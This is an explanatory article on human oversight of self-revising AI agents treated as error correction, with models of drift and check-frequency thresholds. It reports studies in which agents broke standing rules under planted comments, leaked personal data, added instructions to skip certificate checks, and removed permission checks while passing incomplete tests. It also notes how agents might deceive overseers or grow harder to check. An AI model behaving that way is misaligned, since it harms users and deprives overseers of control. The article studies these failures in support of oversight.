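# Human oversight as error correction for AI agents that drift

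## What it means to treat oversight as error correction

Human oversight of an AI agent means that people, or systems working for them, check what the agent does and correct it when it departs from what they want. An agent here is an AI system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out long tasks with little step-by-step supervision. Treating oversight as error correction means analysing it with tools that engineers developed for memory chips, communication lines and computers, where individual parts fail regularly but the whole still has to work.

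The approach suits agents that change themselves as they work. Such an agent may add to its long-term memory, rewrite its standing instructions or edit its own code. Some AI systems also help train other models, and so help set their weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour. Each of these changes is a revision. Misalignment is how far the agent's behaviour or aims depart from a stated reference, and drift is misalignment that builds up over many revisions, each of which may look harmless.

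The problem is largest when AI systems build other AI systems. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May. They then considered a future in which each model designs its successor. In one of several scenarios, they wrote, the rare misalignment in current models might compound from one generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them." They also wrote that well-aligned models might find solutions that people have missed, and that the outcome for alignment was one of the things they were least certain about.

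### A reference, a detector and a way back

A computer can protect a single bit by storing it three times, so that 1 becomes 111. If one copy flips and the memory holds 101, a circuit compares the copies and rewrites the one that differs. The rule that all three copies must agree is the reference, the comparison detects a departure from it, and the rewriting restores the original. The scheme has a weakness that also matters for oversight. If two copies flip before the comparison, the circuit changes 001 to 000, which destroys the last correct copy.

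For an AI agent, the reference might be a written policy, a set of test cases or an earlier version of the agent that its developers approved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where long-running agents go wrong, defines drift as divergence from an explicit reference, measured as deviation from a goal, a plan or a policy. Keeping the text of a reference intact is easy, since digital error correction makes errors in stored information about goals extremely unlikely, as Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* points out. Applying the text to a situation its writers never imagined is much harder, and error-correcting codes don't protect against a change in how the agent interprets it. *Increasingly bizarre typos?*, an essay that applies the theory of reliable computation to human and machine thought, concedes that defining "error" for this kind of intelligence is in general as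 hard as formally specifying the AI. It responds that people can often recognise a mistaken thought more easily than they could have produced the right one. That is plausible for a proof or a program with good tests, but much less certain for an agent's aims, which an overseer can only infer from behaviour.

The overseer, which may be a person, a group or another AI system, is responsible for detecting errors and can correct the agent. People still do most of this work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey by Pan and colleagues in which 74% of 86 deployed systems, across 26 domains, relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a controlled study in which 36 participants oversaw a coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have shown whether the results were sound.

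In most fields, a mistake that goes unnoticed in one experiment tends to surface in later research, or when someone builds the thing and it breaks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that alignment lacks safe feedback loops of this sort. If the first sign that an agent has gone wrong is serious harm, that sign comes too late to be useful.

Restoring an agent can be as simple as reloading yesterday's memory and instructions, provided that the agent does not interfere. Error correction in a memory chip doesn't have this condition, because a flipped bit can't resist correction. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, made "error-tolerant agent designs" a research area because they considered mistakes in early AI systems inevitable. They expected that smarter-than-human systems would by default have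 incentives to deceive their operators. Their group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted AI systems to be corrigible instead. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) defines a system as corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention.

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) proposes "correctability" as a better aim than perfection. Correctability requires that overseers can observe the system's state, that drift produces signals they can detect, and that the system responds when they intervene. The paper ranks silent drift as worse than misalignment that was present from the start, because overseers may not notice the drift until it is too late.

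In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), an agent writes lasting updates to its own behaviour while its weights stay fixed, and an external program decides which updates to keep. The program tests updates by replaying old tasks or monitoring later ones, and admits an update only if performance improves on the target and does not fall on a set of protected cases. It also retests the accumulated updates together and can remove one it admitted earlier, which is a sensible precaution against updates that pass individually but do damage in combination. The protected cases are the reference here, but they are only a sample of what people want from the agent, so an update that changes behaviour outside them can still be admitted.

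### Why small errors do not stay small

Suppose an agent has one yes-or-no disposition, such as whether it reports its own mistakes to its overseers, and that disposition starts out right. At each revision, the disposition flips with an illustrative probability of *p* = 1%, regardless of its current state or what happened at earlier revisions.

Write *m*(*t*) for the chance that the disposition is wrong after *t* revisions. It can be wrong after the next revision in two ways: it was wrong already and did not flip, or it was right and flipped. So

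*m*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *p*) · *m*(*t*) + *p* · (1 − *m*(*t*)).

If *m*(*t*) equals one half, it stays there. Subtracting one half from both sides shows that the distance to one half shrinks by the factor 1 − 2*p* at every revision. Starting from *m*(0) = 0, this gives

*m*(*t*) = (1 − (1 − 2*p*)^*t*) / 2.

With *p* at 1%, the chance of being wrong is about 9% after 10 revisions, 32% after 50, 43% after 100 and 49% after 200. By then the disposition is almost as likely to be wrong as right, and how carefully developers set its starting value has almost no effect on its current value.

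More careful revisions delay this but don't prevent it. At a fault rate of 0.1%, the agent's chance of having a wrong disposition is 9% after 100 revisions and 43% after 1,000, so making faults ten times rarer allows about ten times as many revisions before the risk reaches the same level. The model also underestimates the risk, because in it a wrong disposition can flip back by chance. If a wrong disposition stays wrong, the chance after 100 revisions at a 1% fault rate is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and it approaches 100% as revisions continue.

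If an overseer checks the agent after every tenth revision and always restores the right disposition, the chance of being wrong rises to 9%, drops to zero at the check, and starts rising again. It never exceeds 9%, however long the agent runs. Better revisions alone cannot limit the error this way unless the fault rate is exactly zero. But real overseers sometimes miss faults or introduce new ones, which this example leaves out.

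### What a threshold theorem claims

Engineers of unreliable hardware faced the same difficulty, since the circuits that correct errors are built from the same faulty parts as the circuits they correct. The mathematical answer is a threshold theorem, which states that if every part fails less often than some fixed critical rate, enough redundancy can make the whole as reliable as one likes. Redundancy means using several parts for a job that one could do, so that the others can outvote or repair the one that fails. If the parts fail more often than the critical rate, the guarantee no longer holds, and extra parts may add errors faster than they remove them.

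*Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) bases the argument for quantum computers on replacing each component with a group of components that can tolerate any single fault. The group fails only when at least two faults coincide, which happens with probability of about *C* · *p*², where *p* is the failure rate of one component and *C* depends on how many pairs of faults can do damage. The group is more reliable than a single component whenever *p* is below 1/*C*, and one can repeat the step using the improved groups as components. If *C* = 100, the threshold is 1%. Components that fail once in 1,000 times then give groups that fail once in 10,000, and two more rounds reduce this to once in a million and once in ten billion. Components that fail 2% of the time give groups that fail 4% of the time, then 16%. After one round of grouping, the course cautions, the remaining errors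 may not follow the noise model that described the original ones, a problem that even the hardware proofs have to address.

John von Neumann proved such a theorem for classical computers in the 1950s, using a construction based on repeated voting. Several groups, including Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or, did the same for quantum computers in the 1990s.

Related results for language models have begun to appear. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers a chain of dependent steps in which one uncorrected error ruins everything after it. If the correct output at each step is more probable than any particular wrong output by some fixed margin, then taking the most common of several independent samples at each step keeps the whole chain reliable. The number of samples needed per step grows only logarithmically with the chain's length. *Odds Law* (2026) offers an analogue of the threshold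 theorem for problem-solving, in which checking an answer takes the place of error correction. The critical quantity is how strongly a checker's verdict separates right answers from wrong ones.

Neither result is about alignment. Both assume that a correct output exists, and for an agent's aims it is hard to say what that would be. Having many agents is also not the same as having redundancy. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) notes that the inputs to a gate in a noisy circuit are copies of one another, whereas agents that split a job work on different subtasks, all of which must succeed. Adding such agents adds places where the job can fail.

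### From reliable circuits to reliable arguments

Error correction entered AI alignment as a way to build strong systems out of weak ones. In October 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed "reliability amplification", in which several copies of an agent confer and vote so that the group fails less often than a single copy. He worried that a system of many agents would otherwise be more likely to fail than any one of them.

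The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, came to the question through research on AI safety via debate. In this method, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, AI systems argue against each other before a human judge who could not have settled the matter alone. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a newer version in which one system, the prover, breaks a problem into smaller claims and another, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The prover then picks a claim for the two to examine further. The method is useful only if the argument is stable, meaning that its validity does not depend on arbitrarily small changes in those probabilities.

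Plenty of ordinary reasoning fails that requirement. For example, if an argument has 100 independent steps that must all hold, and each is 99% likely to be right, the conclusion has a 37% chance of holding. At 98% per step, the chance is 13%. Misjudging every step by one percentage point therefore changes the final estimate by a factor of almost three. A conclusion that rests on several separate pieces of evidence is more reliable, because it can still hold if one of them fails.

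UK AISI listed "stability threshold theorems" among the open problems in its alignment team's research agenda of May 2025. The problem then became part of the Alignment Project, an international research fund that UK AISI says is worth over £27 million. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the project's list of research problems, gives error correction as an example of how theorems in other settings turn unstable computations into stable ones, and asks: "Can we develop related theorems for the natural language context?"

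The question is open, but narrower than it looks. A positive answer would show how to restructure a fragile argument so that small errors of judgment do not overturn it. In prover-estimator debate, stability is a condition for usefulness but not for safety, because an honest estimator can beat a false argument without it. Such a theorem would not by itself keep an agent aligned through many revisions of its own memory.

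*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before trusting a system trained through debate. One of its four main claims is that the error rate will not drift past a fixed limit, ε, during deployment, provided that training continues while the system is in use. Another is that the system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate. According to the UK AISI agenda, a low rate may not be enough, because standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly scattered, but a sufficiently advanced model might choose where they fall. This is the main difference between misalignment and hardware faults, since whether a transistor fails does not depend on how much the operation matters. Any theorem for alignment would have to address this difference or assume it away.

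### The questions a designer has to answer

Alignment has no accepted threshold theorem, but anyone setting up oversight for a self-revising agent has to deal with the quantities that such a theorem would relate.

To describe the drift, the designer first specifies whether misalignment is a state that the agent is either in or not, or a distance that can grow. The designer also specifies the fault rate per revision and whether existing misalignment multiplies or fades at later revisions. The next step is to set the check frequency, *q*, which is the chance that a check follows a given revision. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. Ten steps may contain no lasting revisions or several, so a limit on steps does not determine how often to check for drift.

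The checks also need to be good enough, which depends on two numbers: the repair rate, *d*, which is the chance that a check finds and repairs a misaligned agent, and the harmful correction rate, *f*, which is the chance that it makes an aligned agent misaligned. If one overseer isn't good enough, the designer has to decide how many to combine and by what rule. Reviewers' time limits all of these choices, and small differences between agents can considerably change how much review is needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review at a rate of 39.2% and the other at 29.6%.

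After that, the designer has to look for ways in which the calculation could be wrong. Several overseers may make the same mistake for the same reason, in which case five overseers help little more than one. The agent's own revisions may make it easier or harder to correct. Overseers may tire, fall behind or work against one another; at Anthropic, human review of code had already become a bottleneck by mid-2026. Before anyone relies on the plan, it has to be tested against misalignment that the overseers do not know is there.

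## Describing and measuring how the agent drifts

Before estimating how fast an agent drifts, a designer has to define what counts as an error, which depends on the standard used to judge the agent. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents standing rules and then planted comments in the code arguing against them. One rule told the agent to skip a repeated security check so that a payment service would run faster. GPT-5 mini followed this rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in every run. The agent had drifted badly from its instructions, but by the standard of normal security practice it had started out wrong and corrected itself.

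Designers can treat misalignment as a state or as a distance, depending on what they can measure. A yes-or-no test works well when a program can apply it, for example by searching the agent's code for a password that should not be there. Distances pick up smaller changes, but they can measure the wrong thing. The Goal Drift Index in *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) is a weighted sum of four differences between a model's current and original answers: in meaning, in the overall distribution of outputs, in format and in vocabulary. The index also rises when a model replaces a wrong answer with a right one. On the study's programming tasks, the average quality score rose from 0.672 to 0.795, so some of the measured drift there was improvement.

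### Four models of drift

The simplest model has one-way faults, meaning that a disposition stays wrong once it flips. If each revision has probability *p* of causing a fault, the agent is still aligned after *t* revisions with probability (1 − *p*)^*t*, and the average wait for a fault is 1/*p* revisions. At a fault rate of 1%, the average wait is 100 revisions, but half of all agents will have failed by revision 69.

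*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault of this kind. Roesner and Kohno tampered with the benchmark of a system in which one AI agent improves another. The altered tasks used self-signed certificates, credentials that a website issues to itself and browsers normally distrust. In response, the improving agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

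Other properties vary by degree. Suppose that an agent rewrites its notes on how cautious to be at every revision, and that each rewrite moves its caution up or down by a random amount *e*, with an average of zero and a mean square of *s*². If *x*(*t*) is the agent's position relative to the reference, then

*x*(*t* + 1)² = *x*(*t*)² + 2 · *x*(*t*) · *e* + *e*².

The middle term averages to zero because *e* is as likely to point back towards the reference as away from it. The mean-square distance therefore grows by *s*² at each revision, as in any random walk with steps of length *s*, and equals *s*² · *t* after *t* revisions. The typical distance is *s* · √*t*, or 10 steps after 100 revisions and 100 steps after 10,000.

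A small consistent push soon adds more to the drift than the randomness does. If each revision also moves the agent by *b* in the same direction, the mean-square distance becomes *s*² · *t* + *b*² · *t*². If *b* is a tenth of *s*, the two terms are equal after 100 revisions, and after that the second term is larger.

Drift can also feed on itself. An agent that takes a shortcut may record it in memory, treat the record as a precedent and go further next time. The growth factor *a* describes this:

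*x*(*t* + 1) = *a* · *x*(*t*) + *b*.

Starting from zero, the distance after *t* revisions is *b* · (*a*^*t* − 1) / (*a* − 1), or simply *b* · *t* when *a* is exactly 1. Small differences in *a* have very large effects, but only after a while:

| Growth factor | Distance after 10 revisions | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 *b* | 9.9 *b* | 10 *b* |
| 1 | 10 *b* | 50 *b* | 100 *b* |
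| 1.05 | 12.6 *b* | 209 *b* | 2,610 *b* |

If *a* is below 1, the distance settles at *b* / (1 − *a*) even without an overseer, and if *a* is above 1, it grows without limit. After ten revisions, a noisy measurement could easily fail to show whether *a* is below, equal to, or above 1.

Finally, most revisions may do nothing while a rare one does nearly all the damage, as when a developer swaps the underlying model or an agent deletes a safety rule while tidying its instructions. Suppose that each revision has a 1% chance of moving the agent ten units, in either direction with equal probability, and otherwise leaves it alone. The mean-square distance then grows by 0.01 × 10², or 1, per revision. It grows at the same rate in a random walk with steps of one unit, so overseers can't distinguish the two patterns from a graph of mean-square distance. Unlike the walk, though, a jump gives them no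 warning.

### What data would tell them apart

The most useful data come from many copies of the same starting agent, each compared with that original after every revision. An overseer who compares each version only with the previous one will see many small changes but may miss the large change they add up to, which is why Sahoo and colleagues measure drift from the initial model. A designer needs more copies when faults are rarer.

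| Model | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| One-way faults | The share of agents still aligned falls by the same fraction at each revision, and none recovers |
| Random walk | Changes are of similar size and go in both directions; mean-square distance rises in a straight line |
| Self-reinforcing drift | Each change is larger than the last by a constant ratio, *a* |
| Sudden large faults | Long stretches without change, then one revision that accounts for most of the distance |

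The designer can test for self-reinforcement more directly by starting some agents slightly off the reference and seeing whether the gap between them and the others widens. If the gap shrinks, *a* is below 1.

Averages can mislead here as well. In one condition of the experiment by Saebo and colleagues, the model Grok Code Fast 1 broke its rule at every task in one of ten runs and never broke it in the other nine. Something seems to have gone wrong at the very start of that one run, but the average is a steady 10% violation rate, which looks like a constant chance of failure.

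Data of this quality are scarce, especially for slow changes. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that evaluates threats that build up across separate sessions.

### Drift within a single long task

Saebo and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. They did ten runs per condition, each with 12 programming tasks in random order. The rules set utility against privacy, convenience against security, and efficiency against security. For each pair, they tried rules favouring each side, with and without planted comments. The comments ranged from a colleague's casual tip to a warning about a regulator's investigation.

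The comments had a large effect. GPT-5 mini was instructed to export user records without anonymising them. It never broke this rule when the code contained no comments, but broke it almost every time when the comments were present. The agents mostly drifted towards security and privacy, but Grok Code Fast 1, under pressure, exported personal data it was instructed to anonymise.

GPT-5 mini's climb to 100% in the payment-service test could have happened without self-reinforcing drift. If the agent had a constant 30% chance per task of starting to break the rule, and never went back to following it, 96% of runs would be in violation by the ninth task, which is hard to distinguish from 100% with ten runs. The agent had also read more hostile comments by then, so the pressure on it may have grown even if its susceptibility did not. Saebo and colleagues published the agents' logs, which anyone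 could use to check whether a run that broke the rule ever went back to following it.

Some of the violations may have occurred because the agents lost track of the rule, not because their aims changed. An automatic search of code by GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 found that they broke the convenience rule more often as the tasks went on, even without planted comments. But a second AI model, which looked only for deliberate violations, did not find the same pattern. The agents in this study also did not revise their weights or standing instructions. Only the text in front of them accumulated, so these rates are per task and do not translate directly into a fault rate per revision.

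### Levelling off or speeding up

Sahoo and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, revise its answers to 189 tasks up to 20 times each. The tasks covered programming, school mathematics and truthful question answering in equal numbers. The Goal Drift Index rose early and levelled off by the third to fifth cycle. It averaged 0.335, below the alarm threshold of 0.44.

A growth factor below 1 would produce a plateau, but so could the experiment's design. Three of the index's four components cannot exceed 1. The experiment also stopped any run whose index crossed the threshold, so the runs that drifted most contributed no further data. The average also combines 121 tasks on which drift was flat or falling with 68 on which it was rising.

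The study's larger gap is that Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same tasks without their safeguards. They wrote that unmonitored self-improvement would probably drift more, which is plausible, but without that comparison nobody can tell from the study how much the safeguards helped. The results on the truthfulness tasks are also a reason to distrust the index as an alarm. The model violated its constraints 170 times on those tasks, and more than half of the violations were fabrications, yet the average index stayed at 0.354. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that was misaligned from the start could also keep a low score indefinitely.

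*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports the opposite pattern, in which drift accelerates, but all of its figures come from simulation. Rath simulated 847 workflows and used the first 20 interactions of each as the baseline. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. A stability index, on which 1 is perfect, fell by 0.08 points per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 points per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. The projected task success rate was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones.

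The rate of decline rose about 2.4 times over roughly 300 interactions. Taken at face value, that implies a growth factor of about 1.003 per interaction, which would double the rate every 240 interactions. A test lasting 50 interactions would almost certainly miss this acceleration. But the result comes from a simulation and depends on its assumptions. It is not evidence that deployed agents behave this way, so designers can't rely on 73 interactions as a guide to when checks should begin.

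### Faults that enter, persist and return

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of drift over real revisions. A language model repeatedly rewrote a small program that controls when an agent may act, for example by checking whether a user's earlier consent still covers a new request. The model had to make the program more efficient, or in some conditions easier to maintain, without breaking any of the permission rules. Each new version could become the starting point for the next, forming a lineage. The main study followed 2,304 lineages for 12 generations and counted a program as unsafe if it took any action without permission.

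All lineages began with a correct program. On the consent task, when the editor aimed for lower cost and always worked from the current version, only 15.3% of 72 lineages were safe at the third generation. If none had recovered by then, a constant fault rate of about 47% per generation would produce this result. That is far above the 1% in the textbook examples because, in the first three generations, the test for accepting a new version covered only four of the eight categories of situation, so an editor could remove a necessary check and still pass. Under the same conditions, only 2 of 72 lineages ended unsafe on the session task and 1 of 72 on the filesystem task, so an agent's fault rate can vary widely between tasks.

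From the fourth generation the test covered all eight categories, and many lineages recovered. How many depended on what the editor worked from:

| Consent task, 72 lineages each | Unsafe at some point | Unsafe at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Editor revises the current program | 63 | 48 |
| Editor revises the original program | 61 | 7 |

Faults entered about as often in both groups, but they lasted much longer in one. A designer who measured only how often faults arise would have judged the two arrangements equally safe. Checking only the final versions could miss faults that were later corrected. In a follow-up experiment, 39 of 66 lineages edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 were unsafe at some point, but all 66 were correct at the end.

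To study recovery separately from new faults, Zhang and colleagues also started 42 lineages from programs that had already failed. After six generations with full testing, 14 of the 42 were still unsafe when the original editors worked from the failed program, compared with one when they worked from the correct original. Working from the failed program seems to have made repair harder, at least for the weaker editors. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all 42 from either starting point.

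Detection alone did not remove faults. In the follow-up experiment, full testing rejected an unsafe current program 346 times, but the program stayed in use each time because both proposed replacements had also failed and the system kept the current program when nothing passed. All 346 cases came from 45 lineages, where the same code could fail generation after generation. Another part of the study used stored test scores to choose among old versions. After the permission rules changed, this method kept selecting an unsafe program up to the hundredth round of editing in 22 of 48 histories, although the archive in each of those 22 contained a correct one.

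The rule change also produced the study's clearest example of a sudden large fault. After four generations, the experimenters made permission depend on something new, such as whether a third party had withdrawn an earlier grant. Of 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 immediately became unsafe. All had passed every earlier test, and none had just been revised. The programs stored the results of earlier permission checks to save money, which had been harmless until the rules changed. The unedited original programs stayed correct because they checked permission each time. When the rules stayed fixed in the follow-up experiment, programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol were correct in all 792 recorded states, but this measured fault rate of zero did not carry over to new conditions.

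None of the four models fits all of this. One history was correct at round 20, unsafe at round 63, correct at round 68 and unsafe again at round 93, with different code each time, so a fault could be reversed. A designer would need at least a fault rate, a recovery rate and an allowance for sudden changes, and would have to estimate them separately for each kind of task. The results come from small programs with exact rules, and the editors did not change. There is little comparable evidence from other settings. A survey by Chen and colleagues, which Pu and colleagues summarise, found limited evidence of repair across successive systems.

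### Must a closed group of agents lose its safety?

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, named after a social network for AI agents, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that decay is unavoidable in groups of agents that learn only from one another. They describe a trilemma in which no society of agents can keep evolving, remain completely isolated and stay safe all at once.

The argument represents human standards as a probability distribution, π\*, over everything an agent might output, with nearly all the probability on safe outputs. The agents' own distribution at round *t* is *P*(*t*). The loss of safety is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another:

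*D* = Σ π\*(*z*) · log( π\*(*z*) / *P*(*t*)(*z*) ), summed over all outputs *z*.

Isolation means that the agents' next state depends only on their present state and chance, with no further input from π\*. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, processing a message cannot add information about its source, so isolated agents' information about human standards can never increase.

The theorem is sound, but it allows the information about human standards to stay constant. An isolated group that keeps an exact copy of its safety rules loses nothing, just as a memory chip can repair its own bits without outside input. The theorem also concerns information, not behaviour. Agents could retain everything they know about human standards and stop acting on it, or start to follow stored rules more closely than before. Finally, the theorem treats human standards as uncertain and the agents'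 state as carrying information about them. If π\* is a single fixed distribution, as the paper first defines it, that information is zero from the start.

The case for decay therefore depends on a further step about sampling. In each round the agents train on *N* examples of their own output. If a safe behaviour has probability *P*, the chance that none of the *N* examples contains it is (1 − *P*)^*N*. With 1,000 examples, a behaviour that occurs once in 100 outputs is almost certain to appear, but one that occurs once in 1,000 is missing 37% of the time. When a behaviour is missing, nothing in the training data directly maintains it. Wang and colleagues then assume that its expected probability shrinks by a fixed fraction, apart from a small remainder. They derive that if some safe behaviours have already become about as rare as 1 in *N*, those behaviours tend to disappear and the divergence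 grows.

That result is conditional, and in the paper's own corollary isolated evolution only "typically" moves towards worse safety. The assumption about shrinking is also open to doubt. A language model stores related behaviours in the same weights, so training on one can preserve or damage another that the examples leave out. Sampling also loses rare unsafe behaviours in the same way as rare safe ones. Under the divergence, a loss of variety is also measured as a loss of safety, so an agent that answered every request with the same harmless sentence would be infinitely far from π\*.

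The experiments are consistent with decay but don't test its cause. Wang and colleagues ran two closed systems built on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds, one that updated the model by reinforcement learning and one that accumulated shared memories. In the reinforcement-learning system, the harmfulness of answers to adversarial requests rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The memory system became vulnerable more slowly but lost more accuracy on a test of truthfulness. The study had no matching system with outside feedback, so isolation may not have caused these changes. The original model already resisted adversarial requests poorly, with a starting score of 3.6.

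The evidence from Moltbook consists of selected threads. In one, agents joined an invented religion called Crustafarianism, and in another they added details to a plan for destroying civilisation. The threads show that agents sometimes fail to correct each other, but not how often this happens or whether it became more common over time.

A weaker claim still holds: if isolated agents do lose information about what people want, they cannot get it back. The remedies that Wang and colleagues propose, including outside verifiers and periodic comparison with an approved checkpoint, make sense for that reason alone.

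### When no complete reference exists

Forrest Landry, an engineer, and Remmelt, who has presented Landry's arguments to alignment researchers, reject the comparison with error correction more generally. An error-correcting code works on bits whose right value is known, but no list gives the right value of every effect that a learning AI system has on the world. They argue that any method of keeping such a system aligned must detect its effects, compare them with some standard and correct the differences, and that each step is incomplete. Sensors register only a fraction of what happens. Errors are harder to define at higher levels, where a bad strategy is not as clear-cut as a flipped bit. Correction takes time, and small effects that were missed can grow in the meantime. They conclude that no combination of such methods can keep a self-sustaining AI system safe in the long run.

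The point about references is right, but it isn't enough to establish the conclusion. Although some effects will always escape correction, most effects of most actions are harmless, so the argument also has to show that the uncorrected effects grow in a dangerous direction. Landry and Remmelt argue that they would, because selection would favour whatever helps the machines maintain and reproduce themselves, in conditions that people could not survive. This claim implies a growth factor above 1, which nobody has measured.

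A partial reference for good conduct may be enough for many purposes. To stop its payment agent from moving money without authorisation, a bank needs a clear rule for payments and a limit on how far the agent may depart from other policies, but not a complete account of good conduct. The bank then tries to keep the agent's departure below that limit, which is possible even if it never returns to zero. Error-correcting codes are still useful because they can preserve the original tests and an unaltered copy of the original agent for judging later versions.

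The permission experiments support this reply within their narrow domain. When Zhang and colleagues applied the full set of tests from the first generation, all 288 lineages in that condition ended correct, and the programs still cost 43% less to run on average. But tests protect only against failures in the cases they cover. In the histories affected by the rule change, updating the stored scores removed every failure on the expanded test set, yet 3 of 48 programs still acted without permission when tested on combinations of events that the set did not include.

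Landry and Remmelt's objection is strongest when something rewards the agent for departing from what people want in ways that the reference doesn't cover. This was the case in the early generations of the consent task, where the editors were under pressure to cut costs and half of the categories went untested. Most lineages became unsafe within three revisions.

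## How often oversight must intervene

To isolate the effect of frequency, we can assume that every check finds any misalignment and immediately restores the agent to the reference. The number of revisions that can safely pass between checks then depends on how the agent drifts.

### Faults, random walks and jumps

With one-way faults, the chance that the agent is misaligned *j* revisions after a check is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*j*, which is close to *p* · *j* while it is small. If a check follows every *T* revisions, this chance climbs in nearly a straight line from zero to about *p* · *T* and then drops back. The average misaligned share is therefore about

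*p* · *T* / 2.

If the fault rate is 1% and the overseer checks every ten revisions, the agent is misaligned about 5% of the time. To reduce this to 1%, the overseer has to check every two revisions or lower the fault rate to 0.2%. Halving the interval between checks roughly halves the time the agent spends misaligned, whatever the starting interval, so this kind of drift has no critical checking frequency.

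Checks also work better when they are evenly spaced. Suppose the overseer instead has a 10% chance of checking after each revision, so checks still come every ten revisions on average. Just after a revision, the long-run misaligned share is *p* / (*p* + *q* − *p* · *q*), or 9.2%, compared with 5.3% on the fixed schedule. Random checking leaves some long gaps, and faults are more likely to fall in a long gap because it contains more revisions.

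For a random walk with steps of typical size *s*, the typical distance after *T* revisions is *s* · √*T*. Keeping it within a tolerated distance *L* requires

*T* ≤ (*L* / *s*)².

Steps of 0.02 and a limit of 0.2 allow 100 revisions between checks. This interval is lenient, because about a third of agents would be past the limit by the time of the check. If only one in twenty may be past it, the interval falls to 26 revisions. A steady push in one direction also shortens the original interval. With a push of a tenth of a step per revision, the typical distance reaches the limit after about 62 revisions instead of 100.

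Rare, large jumps make this formula misleading. In the earlier example of a 1% chance per revision of jumping ten units, the mean-square distance matches that of a random walk with steps of one unit, so the formula gives 25 revisions for a limit of five units. But a single jump exceeds the limit, and 22% of agents will have jumped by then. The designer should treat such jumps as one-way faults and, where possible, check right after the events that cause them. A schedule based only on the number of revisions would not have triggered a check in response to the rule change in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which made programs unsafe without any new revision.

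### A threshold for drift that feeds on itself

Now suppose that each revision multiplies the agent's distance from the reference by a growth factor *a* above 1 and then adds a random step of typical size *s*. Let *M*(*t*) be the mean-square distance after *t* revisions. Without checks, one revision turns *M* into *a*² · *M* + *s*². If a check then follows with probability *q* and resets the distance to zero, only the unchecked fraction, 1 − *q*, keeps its error:

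*M*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *q*) · (*a*² · *M*(*t*) + *s*²).

Each round multiplies the existing error by (1 − *q*) · *a*². If this product is below 1, the mean square settles at (1 − *q*) · *s*² / (1 − (1 − *q*) · *a*²). If it is 1 or more, the mean square grows without limit. The check frequency therefore has to exceed

1 − 1/*a*².

With *a* = 1.1, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.21, or about 17.4%. The typical distance rises steeply as the check frequency falls toward this threshold. It settles at 2.1 steps with a check frequency of 30%, 5 steps at 20%, and about 10 steps at 18%. At 17%, it never settles.

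The same expression appears in an engineering problem. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004) studied how well a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, can track a moving object when some measurements are lost. They proved that the average squared error of the estimate stays finite if measurements arrive above a critical rate, and can grow without limit at or below that rate. For a single quantity that grows by a factor of 1.25 per step, the critical rate is 36%. In one of their simulations, raising the arrival rate slightly past the critical value made the error about a thousand times smaller.

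For systems with several interacting quantities, they could give only upper and lower bounds. The lower bound is 1 − 1/*a*² for the fastest-growing part of the system. Mo and Sinopoli later calculated the exact value under mild conditions in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010). An agent can also drift in several ways at once, and by the same reasoning, checks frequent enough for most kinds of drift may be too rare for the fastest.

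In the setting of Sinopoli and colleagues, a measurement improves the observer's knowledge but leaves the object where it is, whereas a check in the agent model moves the agent back. An overseer who always knew how far an agent had drifted but could not restore it would meet their condition and still have a runaway agent. Their filter also uses an exact description of the system, including its growth factor, which an overseer would have to estimate. They assume that measurements are lost independently of each other and of the object's position. They acknowledge that this assumption would fail in a pursuit game, where evaders may move near the edge of the sensor network. It would also fail for oversight if agents became harder to check as they drifted, for instance by keeping fewer logs.

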